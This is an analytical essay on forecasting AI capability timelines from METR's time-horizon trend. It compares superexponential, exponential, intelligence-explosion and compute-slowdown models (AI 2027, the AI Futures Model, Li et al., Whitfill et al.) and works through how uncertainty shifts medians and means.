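The medians of Lifland's six gaps other than the time horizon add up to 24.5 months, but the median of their sum is about 30 months at a correlation of 0.7. Adding up the medians in the published table would therefore make this part of the forecast about half a year too short, before accounting for AI speeding up research.

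## Curves that steepen: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months is for the doubling time at the start of the forecast. In 45% of their simulations, growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time then shrinks and the time horizon curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. This makes the arrival date depend less on the distance to the target, but adds uncertainty about how quickly the doublings get shorter.

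### A limit on the wait

In these futures, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. N doublings then take

T = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … + T₀(1 − a)^(N−1).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − a and subtracting the result from the original equation cancels all but two terms on the right. Dividing by a then gives

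T = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)^N) / a.

If a is zero, every doubling takes T₀ and the wait is N × T₀, as in the constant-rate model. If a is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The forecast's point estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months, and Jurkovic's target time horizon is ten doublings away. Reaching it takes 45 months if the doubling time stays constant, 29 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 72 months if each is 10% longer.

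When a is positive, (1 − a)^N approaches zero as N grows, so the wait can never exceed T₀/a, whatever the target. With these numbers the limit is 45 months, after which the formula gives an infinite time horizon. (The limit equals the constant-rate wait for ten doublings only because a is one tenth.)

The limit makes disagreements about the target much less important. Lifland's target is about six doublings beyond Jurkovic's. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, those six doublings add 27 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they add about seven months. Disagreements about the starting speed matter as much as before, because T is still proportional to T₀.

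### Uncertainty about the steepening

For a given first doubling time, T falls as a rises, so if a is the only uncertain input, the median date is the date at the median value of a. If a is equally likely to be −0.1, 0 or 0.1, the median wait for ten doublings is 45 months, the same as when a is known to be 0. The mean wait is 49 months, because lengthening doubling times (a = −0.1) add 27 months, while shrinking ones (a = 0.1) save only 16.

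This imbalance grows with the distance to the target. Thirty doublings take 43 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, 135 months if they are all the same length, and almost 62 years if each is 10% longer than the last. The median of the three is 135 months, or a little over 11 years, but the mean is more than 25 years.

*AI 2027* gave a 45% probability to doubling times shrinking, 45% to their staying constant and 10% to their lengthening. The table shows how these probabilities affect the wait for ten doublings, in months. The third column uses a lognormal distribution for the first doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and a log-spread of 0.5.

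| Probability of shrinking, constant and lengthening doublings | Median, first doubling time known | Median, first doubling time uncertain | Mean, first doubling time known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 45 | 39 | 41 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 29 | 36 | 38 |

If the first doubling time is known, the *AI 2027* weights leave the median at 45 months, because shrinking doubling times have less than half the probability. If they have more than half, the median jumps to 29 months. Uncertainty about the first doubling time smooths out this jump, so the median moves earlier as soon as the weights favour steepening. In such a forecast, the median can come earlier because the forecaster believes growth will probably speed up, not because they are more uncertain.

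### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal objected that the forecast gave no reason for choosing 10% and no range around it. Every simulated future with a steepening curve used the same value, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The graph on the *AI 2027* website described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, not 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone would cut the time to an infinite horizon from 45 months to 30.

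titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on today's horizon. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. If the doublings shrink by 10% each time, the wait for a target originally ten doublings away grows by only 15 months. The steepening futures therefore kept the peak early. They had slightly less than half the probability, so the median depended heavily on the other futures, where the extra doublings take much longer.

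Another objection was that past data could not justify this particular curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they fit. The shrinking-doublings curve, with a shrinkage of about 8%, reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other curve also steepened, but gave a horizon of only a few months at that date.

The model also added a speedup for AI's help with research on top of the chosen growth curve, so even the futures labelled exponential were superexponential in calendar time. The median steepening curve, when extended back from 2025, did not fit the earlier data.

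### Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a comment and then at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They agreed that the forecast contained errors and paid titotal $500 for finding some of them, but they defended using a steepening curve.

On the 15-nanosecond test, they argued that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on capability rather than the calendar date. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, moving back 36 doublings would raise the first doubling time from 4.5 months to about 16 years, and the horizon would not become infinite for more than 160 years.

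titotal's test held the first doubling time fixed, while the reply holds the whole curve fixed and changes only the starting point. The reply makes better sense of the theory, but the original simulation did not work that way. The difference also affects realistic errors. If the true starting horizon was half the measured one, the ten-doubling target would arrive five months later on the shifted curve, but only a month and a half later in a simulation that kept the first doubling at 4.5 months.

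The poor fit to past data came largely from a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research speed. Lifland's median estimates were a speed-up of 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway between the two, the code gave 3.06 times, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later and made the steepening curve fit the past much better. According to the reply, the good fit was partly luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

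An updated version of the model, released around the time of the critique, treated the shrinkage as uncertain and allowed growth to stay exponential for a while before steepening. These two changes, a few smaller ones, and corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson moved Lifland's median with the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

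### The case for steepening

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the 45% weight on steepening had been too low, and they based this mainly on two conceptual arguments.

According to the first argument, an AI much better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth must become superexponential at some point if AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress. The original forecast had mentioned this argument but presented it as doubtful, because METR compares an AI's success rate with a fixed percentage, not with people's success rate. Even an AI better than people might always have a finite horizon if it failed more often on longer tasks.

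Lifland later came to think an infinite horizon was more likely, partly because of a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times faster. Suppose an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of completing a very long task. A coder who can make 100 independent attempts in the same time has an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, which is enough to put the task within that coder's 80% time horizon. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can tell which one worked.

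The second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of specialised knowledge, but an AI that can keep a project on course for 1,000 years probably already has the skills needed for a 2,000-year project. titotal doubted that this applies to current AI, which learns from large amounts of data, because examples and tutorials are much more common for short tasks than for long ones.

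Neither argument establishes when the steepening begins. Lifland suspected that it becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and that the formula was too steep at shorter horizons. He kept the formula because he found no equally simple alternative that worked better. When the steepening starts matters a great deal for nearby targets. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, Jurkovic's target is about 44 months away, almost the same as with no steepening. Lifland's target, 16 doublings away, would take about 60 months, compared with 72 at a constant rate and 37 if the steepening began at once.

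### Hilton's objection to superexponential fits

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in one of his short posts (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*) that nobody should give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. He accepted that growth could eventually become superexponential if AI starts to speed up AI research, but argued that the measurements provide almost no evidence about when this would happen or how fast the curve would steepen.

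Hilton thought the faster growth in recent data had a temporary cause. Companies had begun to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The companies used little computing power for this at first and could increase it quickly, but that growth has to slow once this training accounts for a large share of total costs. Hilton also gave a theoretical reason to expect a constant doubling time. Tasks twice as long give feedback half as often, so training an AI to do them should take about twice as much computing power. The horizon should therefore grow exponentially if computing power does.

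A short record makes it hard to tell a steepening curve from an exponential with a constant doubling time. Suppose both start with a doubling of 4.5 months, and each doubling on the steepening curve takes 10% less time than the last. After one year the steepening curve is only about 20% higher, which is less than METR's error of about a factor of two for a single model. After two years it is almost four times higher, but a constant doubling time of 3.3 months would reach the same level. A forecaster would need accurate measurements during those two years to know whether growth was accelerating or had been faster from the start.

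Hilton recommended a constant growth rate with a wide margin of error instead of a superexponential fit. The rate would be estimated from a period of past data about as long as the forecast, so a one-year forecast would use the last year's data and a five-year forecast the last five years'. Since growth has been faster recently, his method gives longer doubling times for more distant targets, whereas a superexponential curve gives shorter ones.

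Lifland agreed with most of this. He said the existing data did not favour either shape by much, and that he gave weight to steepening because of the conceptual arguments. Their main disagreement was about very long tasks. Lifland found it extremely unintuitive that going from one-million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would take as much additional effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. Hilton thought a ten-million-year project could be much harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone has to combine ten intricate results.

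Hilton also objected that an infinite horizon assumes perfect reliability. An AI that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete fewer ten-million-year tasks, even if each is just ten of the shorter ones in a row. Lifland called this the main argument against an infinite horizon, although he found it hard to believe that an AI near the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at some length of task. If the failure rate per year of work stayed constant, Hilton's AI would have an 80% horizon of about 22 million years. Growth might have to become superexponential to reach even that finite horizon within a few decades. A finite limit therefore removes the strict proof that growth must steepen, but steepening remains possible.

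In a later post, Hilton described possible evidence against his view. AI's progress in mathematics had surprised him, and the length of mathematical work it could do seemed to have grown faster than exponentially. He wrote that a careful study confirming this would count substantially against his argument. Such a study would have to account for how much computing power each AI used on a problem and for the tendency to publicise successes. A reader replied that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability showed no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that the index might rise steadily even while the length of work AI could do, measured in human working time, grew faster than exponentially.

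### How the AI Futures Model treats each doubling

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model still extends METR's trend, but its main milestone is now an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. An automated coder needs less speed and efficiency than a superhuman coder.

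The new model represents all three shapes with one number, d, which equals 1 − a. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as much progress as the one before. Growth is superexponential if d is below one, exponential if d equals one, and slower than exponential if d is above one. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, which means each doubling requires 8% less progress than the last. He rejected a much steeper 0.7 partly because it fitted past data badly.

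The model measures progress by growth in effective compute, not in months. With a d of 0.92, reaching an infinite horizon takes a finite amount of progress, 12.5 times what the first doubling needs. The date also depends on how quickly companies add computing power and staff and how much AI helps with research. If their investment slows, successive doublings can take more calendar time even though each requires less progress.

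The forecast dates depend heavily on d. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 with the default settings moves superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR warns that the model is highly sensitive to the exact degree of steepening, about which there is little data.

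Kokotajlo tried exponential growth with his own settings, and his forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, the date became 2030. A faster constant trend can therefore have much of the same effect as steepening. For a target ten doublings away, a d of 0.92 shortens the wait as much as cutting a constant doubling time by 29%, if progress otherwise continues at a steady pace. Kokotajlo added that the required horizon might also need to change, because a forecaster who expects exponential growth interprets horizon lengths differently.

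### Median inputs and the median of the simulations

The model produces a distribution of dates by running many simulations with different settings. Simulations in which AI improves quickly at coding also tend to have it improve quickly at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. This correlation makes very early and very late dates more likely than they would be if the two rates were drawn independently.

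A single run with every input at its median gives a superhuman coder in December 2031. The original time-horizon model had a median of August 2027, and the median of the simulations is about five years later, around the middle or second half of 2032. That is probably within a year of the single run's date, although "five years" is too rounded for an exact comparison.

The old model shows why a run with median inputs can mislead. With every input except the curve's shape at its median, it gave January 2027 for shrinking doublings and September 2028 for constant ones. Shrinking doublings had a probability of only 45%, so a forecaster who also set the shape to its median would have chosen constant doublings and got a date 13 months later than the median of all the simulations. The new model's date of December 2031 is almost five years later than the first of these runs but only 3.25 years later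 than the second, so the size of the revision depends on which run is used for comparison.

The simulated dates have a long late tail. AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason is slower growth in computing power and staff in later years. If a run hasn't reached the target before growth slows, the remaining progress takes longer.

### Why the dates moved

AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so doubling the effectiveness of research permanently doubled the speed of progress. It also overestimated how much AI would help in that period, partly because of the bug that titotal's critique had exposed. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and treating the computing power needed for experiments as a separate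 input added another. New parameter estimates added the remaining year, more than half of it because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Steepening changed little, from 10% per doubling in the old model's steepening futures to a median of 8% in the new model. Most of the five-year delay therefore came from other parts of the model, even though much of the criticism had been about the curve's shape.

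Both forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His instinct to add time to the previous model's forecast had turned out to be right. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. His 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were therefore about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the end of 2025. A lognormal distribution with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile only about 28 years from that date.

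Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. He leaned towards Hilton's explanation of the recent speed-up, because other benchmarks that he did not expect to grow superexponentially had sped up too. But he thought the steepening might already have begun, and he worried that by 2027 METR might no longer be able to measure horizons long enough to tell.

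## A model of runaway AI research with an uncertain exponent

*AI 2027* gets its steepening curves by assuming that each doubling takes a chosen percentage less time than the last. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint by Xiaoyu Li and three co-authors, the steepening comes from a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI. Li and colleagues took this loop from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper on whether automated research could squeeze years of progress into months. In the preprint's model, capability either becomes infinite on a finite date (the "explosion") or never does.

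### The feedback equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, and E the amount of research labour. In a standard economic model of innovation, quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Substituting this gives

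dA/dt = c · A^(1+e), with e = λ − β = β(r − 1) and r = λ/β.

The growth rate at any moment is therefore c·A^e. The ratio r measures the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the growing difficulty of research uses up, so growth accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

When r exceeds 1, the equation reaches infinity after a time 1/(e·g), where g is today's growth rate. Chan and colleagues give central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.386 and e is 0.39. They also estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, which makes g about 0.154 a month. With these values, the equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, compared with 10% less in *AI 2027*.

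This calculation assumes that 4.5 months would be the doubling time if today's growth rate stayed constant. If instead the first doubling takes 4.5 months with growth already accelerating, the explosion comes after 19 months.

Li and colleagues warn that their dates illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes full automation from the start, so a real forecast would have to add the time until AI can do all the research.

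### Random timing and an uncertain exponent

Li and colleagues then let improvements arrive at random. Each one multiplies capability by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as capability rises. With r known to be 1.386, larger improvements make the explosion date more uncertain. The 90% interval is 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement adds 1% to capability, 9.7 to 31.9 months if each doubles it, and 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten.

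Very long waits are still extremely unlikely. Later improvements come quickly, so a long wait usually requires an exceptionally slow start, and the probability of such a start falls exponentially with the length of the wait. When each improvement doubles capability, the chance of waiting more than five years is about one in 7,000, and more than ten years about one in four billion.

Uncertainty about e makes long waits far more likely. Ignoring the random timing, the explosion happens but takes longer than t if e is between zero and 1/(g·t). When t is large, this range is narrow, and the probability that e falls in it is roughly its width times the probability density of e at zero. Doubling t halves the width, so the probability of waiting longer than t falls only as 1/t. The mean wait is therefore infinite even if the forecaster is certain that the explosion will happen, much as it was for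 a constant growth rate that might be close to zero. Li and colleagues prove that including the random timing does not change this result.

In their illustration, r has a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. There is a 74.3% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Capping the waits makes their mean finite, but the mean then rises by about 20 months each time the cap increases tenfold.

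### The effect of leaving out the futures without an explosion

The median of 17.3 months leaves out the 25.7% of futures in which r is 1 or less and no explosion ever happens. So although it is close to the 16.65 months for r = 1.386, this doesn't show that uncertainty about r hardly affects the median.

With those futures included, the median wait is about 27.5 months. This is the explosion time at the distribution's median r, 1.23, because a higher r always means an earlier explosion. Including them also raises the chance of no explosion within five years from 15% to 37%.

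Leaving out those futures can also make greater uncertainty look like faster progress. Suppose a forecaster keeps the median r at 1.23 but doubles its log-spread. The median wait over all futures stays at 27.5 months, and the chance that no explosion happens rises from 26% to 37%. Yet among the futures with an explosion, the median wait falls from 17.3 months to about 9.4. Widening the distribution moves many of the slower cases below r = 1, which excludes them from this median, and makes some of the remaining cases faster.

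More variance makes the forecaster less confident that the explosion will happen at all, even though the median is shorter. Someone who read only the median would wrongly conclude that more variance brings the explosion forward.

### Replacing infinity with a fixed target

No real system reaches infinite capability. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use such equations generally expect them to stop matching reality before the explosion date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

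A forecaster can ask instead when capability will reach M times today's level. At a capability of x natural-log units above today's, the growth rate is g·exp(ex), so the next small step dx takes dx/(g·exp(ex)). Adding up these steps from zero to ln M gives

T = (1 − M^(−e)) / (e·g).

When e is positive and M is very large, M^(−e) is almost zero, so T is close to the explosion time. As e approaches zero, T approaches ln M/g, the wait under constant exponential growth. The table shows the waits in months for an initial growth rate of 0.154 a month.

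| r | e | 1,000 times today's level | A million times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.65 |
| 1.23 | 0.24 | 22 | 26 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 90 | never |
| 0.727 | −0.28 | 135 | about 1,040 | never |

The infinite mean therefore applies only to the explosion date. A thousandfold target has a finite wait at e = 0, and nearby values of e give similar waits. Under Li and colleagues' distribution for r, the median wait for that target is 22 months and the mean is about 40. If r were known to be 1.23, both would be 22 months, so here too uncertainty about r raises the mean but not the median.

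When e is only just above zero, almost all of the wait for the explosion comes after capability has passed any realistic target. If e is 0.01, capability reaches 1,000 times today's level in 43 months, but the explosion takes 54 years. Halfway through those 54 years, capability is already about 10³⁰ times today's level. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI automates its own research, software efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching practical limits. Capability would reach even the upper end of that range after about 17 years. The longest waits in the 1/t tail are therefore for capability that the software could never reach.

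Delays in the feedback loop also affect the two dates differently. Training and deploying a new system takes time, and Ord shows that if each trip around the loop takes at least some fixed time, capability can grow faster than exponentially but can't become infinite in finite time. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, their equation has no explosion date, but a numerical solution shows capability still reaching 1,000 times today's level after about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months without the delay.

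### The estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values for r, the returns to research effort, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Doubling research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r. Ho and Whitfill compared improvements in software with the number of research papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

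Chan and colleagues list three 90% intervals for r. Li and colleagues based their distribution on one of them, apparently the one for computer vision, but took their fixed value of 1.386 from averages across all three fields. Comparing 16.65 months with 17.3 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The next table applies Li and colleagues' method to each interval, with β kept at 1.01 and waits in months.

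| 90% interval for r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Median explosion wait if r exceeds 1 | Median explosion wait, all futures | Median wait for 1,000 times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 17.3 | 27.5 | 22 |
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 12.8 | 446 | 43 |
| 1.069 to 3.212 | 97% | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The interval from 0.380 to 2.708 gives the lowest chance of an explosion, but in the futures that have one, the median date is earlier than under the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The wider interval's median wait for an explosion across all futures, 37 years, also depends on the choice of a lognormal distribution. A lognormal fitted to the two ends of that interval has a median r of 1.01, lower than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Raising r from 1.01 to 1.2 would shorten the wait for an explosion from 37 years to less than three, but would shorten the wait for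 the thousandfold target much less, from 43 months to 24.

Even an exact value of r would not determine the date, because e also depends on β. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.386, but e would fall to 0.195 and the explosion would take 33 months instead of 16.65. The data constrain λ and β separately even less well than their ratio. Chan and colleagues' value of λ is 1.40, and Ho and Whitfill consider estimates above 1 unrealistic because they imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress.

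Computing power could change the forecast even more. Research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour, and in a software-driven explosion the supply of computing power stays roughly fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for about two thirds of research input. Under one common assumption about how it combines with labour, this divides every estimate of r by three, putting them all below 1. Dividing 1.386 by three would lengthen the wait for the thousandfold target from 15.5 months to about 41 years, starting from the same growth rate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments.

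Other errors could push r in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from bigger computers. But most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used similar methods on several kinds of software and estimated r at 0.825 for computer chess, which had the best data.

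An explosion is harder to achieve in a newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Growth in this model eventually depends on the smaller of two returns, one from running AI more efficiently and the other from AI taking over tasks that only humans could do before. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If each independently had Li and colleagues' distribution for r, the chance of an explosion would fall from 74% to 55%, and the median of the smaller return would be only 1.04.

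Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments to narrow the range, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Watching AI progress alone might reveal r too late. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer who saw every improvement and knew the starting rate would need to tell r = 1.386 from r = 1 with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement added 1% to capability, the observer would need about 6.6 months on average, leaving about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement doubled capability, the observer would need about 17 months, leaving less than two.

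## Trends that slow or stop

A growth trend may slow or stop before capability reaches the target, for example because AI companies can no longer afford to expand their computing power at the same pace. A forecaster who allows for this gets a later median date, even if their best guess of the current growth rate stays the same.

### How a possible stall moves the median

Suppose capability never reaches the target with probability p. Let F(t) be the chance of arrival by time t in the other futures. The chance of arrival by time t over all futures is then (1 − p) × F(t), which equals one half when

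F(t) = 0.5 / (1 − p).

If p is 20%, the median date moves from the 50th percentile of the no-stall distribution to the 62.5th. If p is 50% or more, the chance of arrival never reaches 50%, so there is no median date.

The table shows the effect for a target ten doublings away. The doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, as in *AI 2027*. If a stall is impossible, the median wait is 47 months.

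| Chance of a stall before the target | 10th percentile (months) | Median (months) | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 47 | 29% |
| 10% | 26 | 51 | 26% |
| 20% | 27 | 56 | 23% |
| 40% | 29 | 77 | 17% |
| 45% | 30 | 92 | 16% |
| 50% | 31 | none | 15% |

Raising the stall risk from zero to 20% delays the median arrival date by about eight months, but raising it from 40% to 45% delays it by 15 months. The 10th percentile moves by only six months across the whole table, so stall risk matters much less to someone preparing for an early arrival.

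The shift in the median also depends on how uncertain the growth rate is. With a log-spread of 1 instead of 0.5, a 20% chance of a stall moves the median from 47 months to 65. If the growth rate were known exactly, the median would stay at 47 months until the chance of a stall reached one half, after which there would be no median date.

A slowdown delays the median forecast less than a stall does. If there is a 20% chance that the doubling time doubles after two years, the median is about 50 months, compared with 56 months for the same chance of a stall, because 30% of the scenarios with a slowdown still reach the target by month 50.

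### Tying the time horizon to computing power

The most concrete reason to expect a slowdown is the cost of computing power. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid expansion of AI computing can last only a few more years, because continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay METR's milestones.

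Their model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, here training compute times the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve as in the model of runaway research, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, except that E now stands for the computing power used in experiments, not research labour. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles within months at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research computing. Together, these assumptions give

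growth rate of the time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power,

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. With ε at 0.45, their estimate from two families of other companies' models, and λ/β at 0.95, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, ten doublings of computing power bring almost nine doublings of the horizon.

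To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic chart, the horizon rose in nearly a straight line as compute increased about 10,000-fold, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They considered this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

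The forecast's figures for future computing power come from OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

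Delays are longer for more distant targets because more of the progress happens at the slower rate. Suppose growth falls to 28% of its old rate at the start of 2028, a figure chosen to roughly match the published delays. Each year of progress on the old trend then takes about 3.6 years. A target due in mid-2029 arrives about four years late, and one due in autumn 2030 arrives about seven years late. The slowdown also widens the forecast interval. METR's original 80% interval for a one-month horizon, mid-2028 to mid-2030, would become late 2029 to late 2036.

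If the levelling off at the top is real, the delays are longer still. Allowing for it raised the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

### Testing the compute model

Nobody can check the forecast dates yet because the projected slowdown is not due until about 2028, but later evidence already casts doubt on the assumption that the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth is constant. According to *METR Time Horizons*, both had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, but in 2024 and 2025 horizons grew about tenfold a year without a matching acceleration in computing costs. On a logarithmic scale, horizons grew almost twice as much as before for the same growth in computing power.

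The post attributed the extra growth mainly to reinforcement learning and predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It had not done so by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

According to the post's calculation, a temporary speed-up lasting two years would leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, a gain equal to about two years of progress at the old rate. Every later target would therefore arrive about two years earlier, however distant it was. The delay from a permanent slowdown, by contrast, grows with the distance to the target.

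Some recent progress may depend on unusually fast growth in computing power. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's strong results might come from a large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, slower spending growth would probably slow progress, as Whitfill and colleagues predict.

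In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this kind of feedback because it treats computing power as the only limit on research, so additional AI labour has no effect.

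The size of the feedback is uncertain. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original paper, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). According to Infobae, METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

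Computing power could remain important even with feedback. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and this labour grows in proportion to both software quality and computing power. Let r be λ/β and α be labour's share of research input. If αr is below 1, algorithms improve at r/(1 − αr) times the growth rate of computing power. With r at 0.95, the time horizon grows 23% faster than in the original model if labour's share is one third, and 84% faster if it is two thirds. If compute growth then fell to 28% of its old rate, horizon growth would fall to 34% or 52% of the old trend, respectively, instead of 28%. Software progress can accelerate without more computing power only if αr is greater than 1.

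Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, which is consistent with a slowdown in 2028.

### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Computing power might only slow the trend, but some forecasters expect capability to approach a ceiling. The usual model is an S-curve, or sigmoid:

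X(t) = L / (1 + exp(−g(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling, and t₀ is the turning point, when capability X reaches half the ceiling and its yearly gains begin to shrink. Well before the turning point, the S-curve is almost the same as an exponential with growth rate g. The ratio of the S-curve to that exponential is exactly 1 − X/L, and the S-curve's growth rate at any moment is g × (1 − X/L).

A technology four doublings below its ceiling, at about 6% of L, is therefore only 6% below the exponential and growing 6% more slowly. METR's error for a single model is about a factor of two, and the S-curve falls that far behind the exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling, with one doubling left. Data on many models can reveal a smaller gap, but the forecaster has to estimate g from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate of g can account for most of the gap. METR gives a similar reason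 for not using an S-curve, which is that when all the data come from the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

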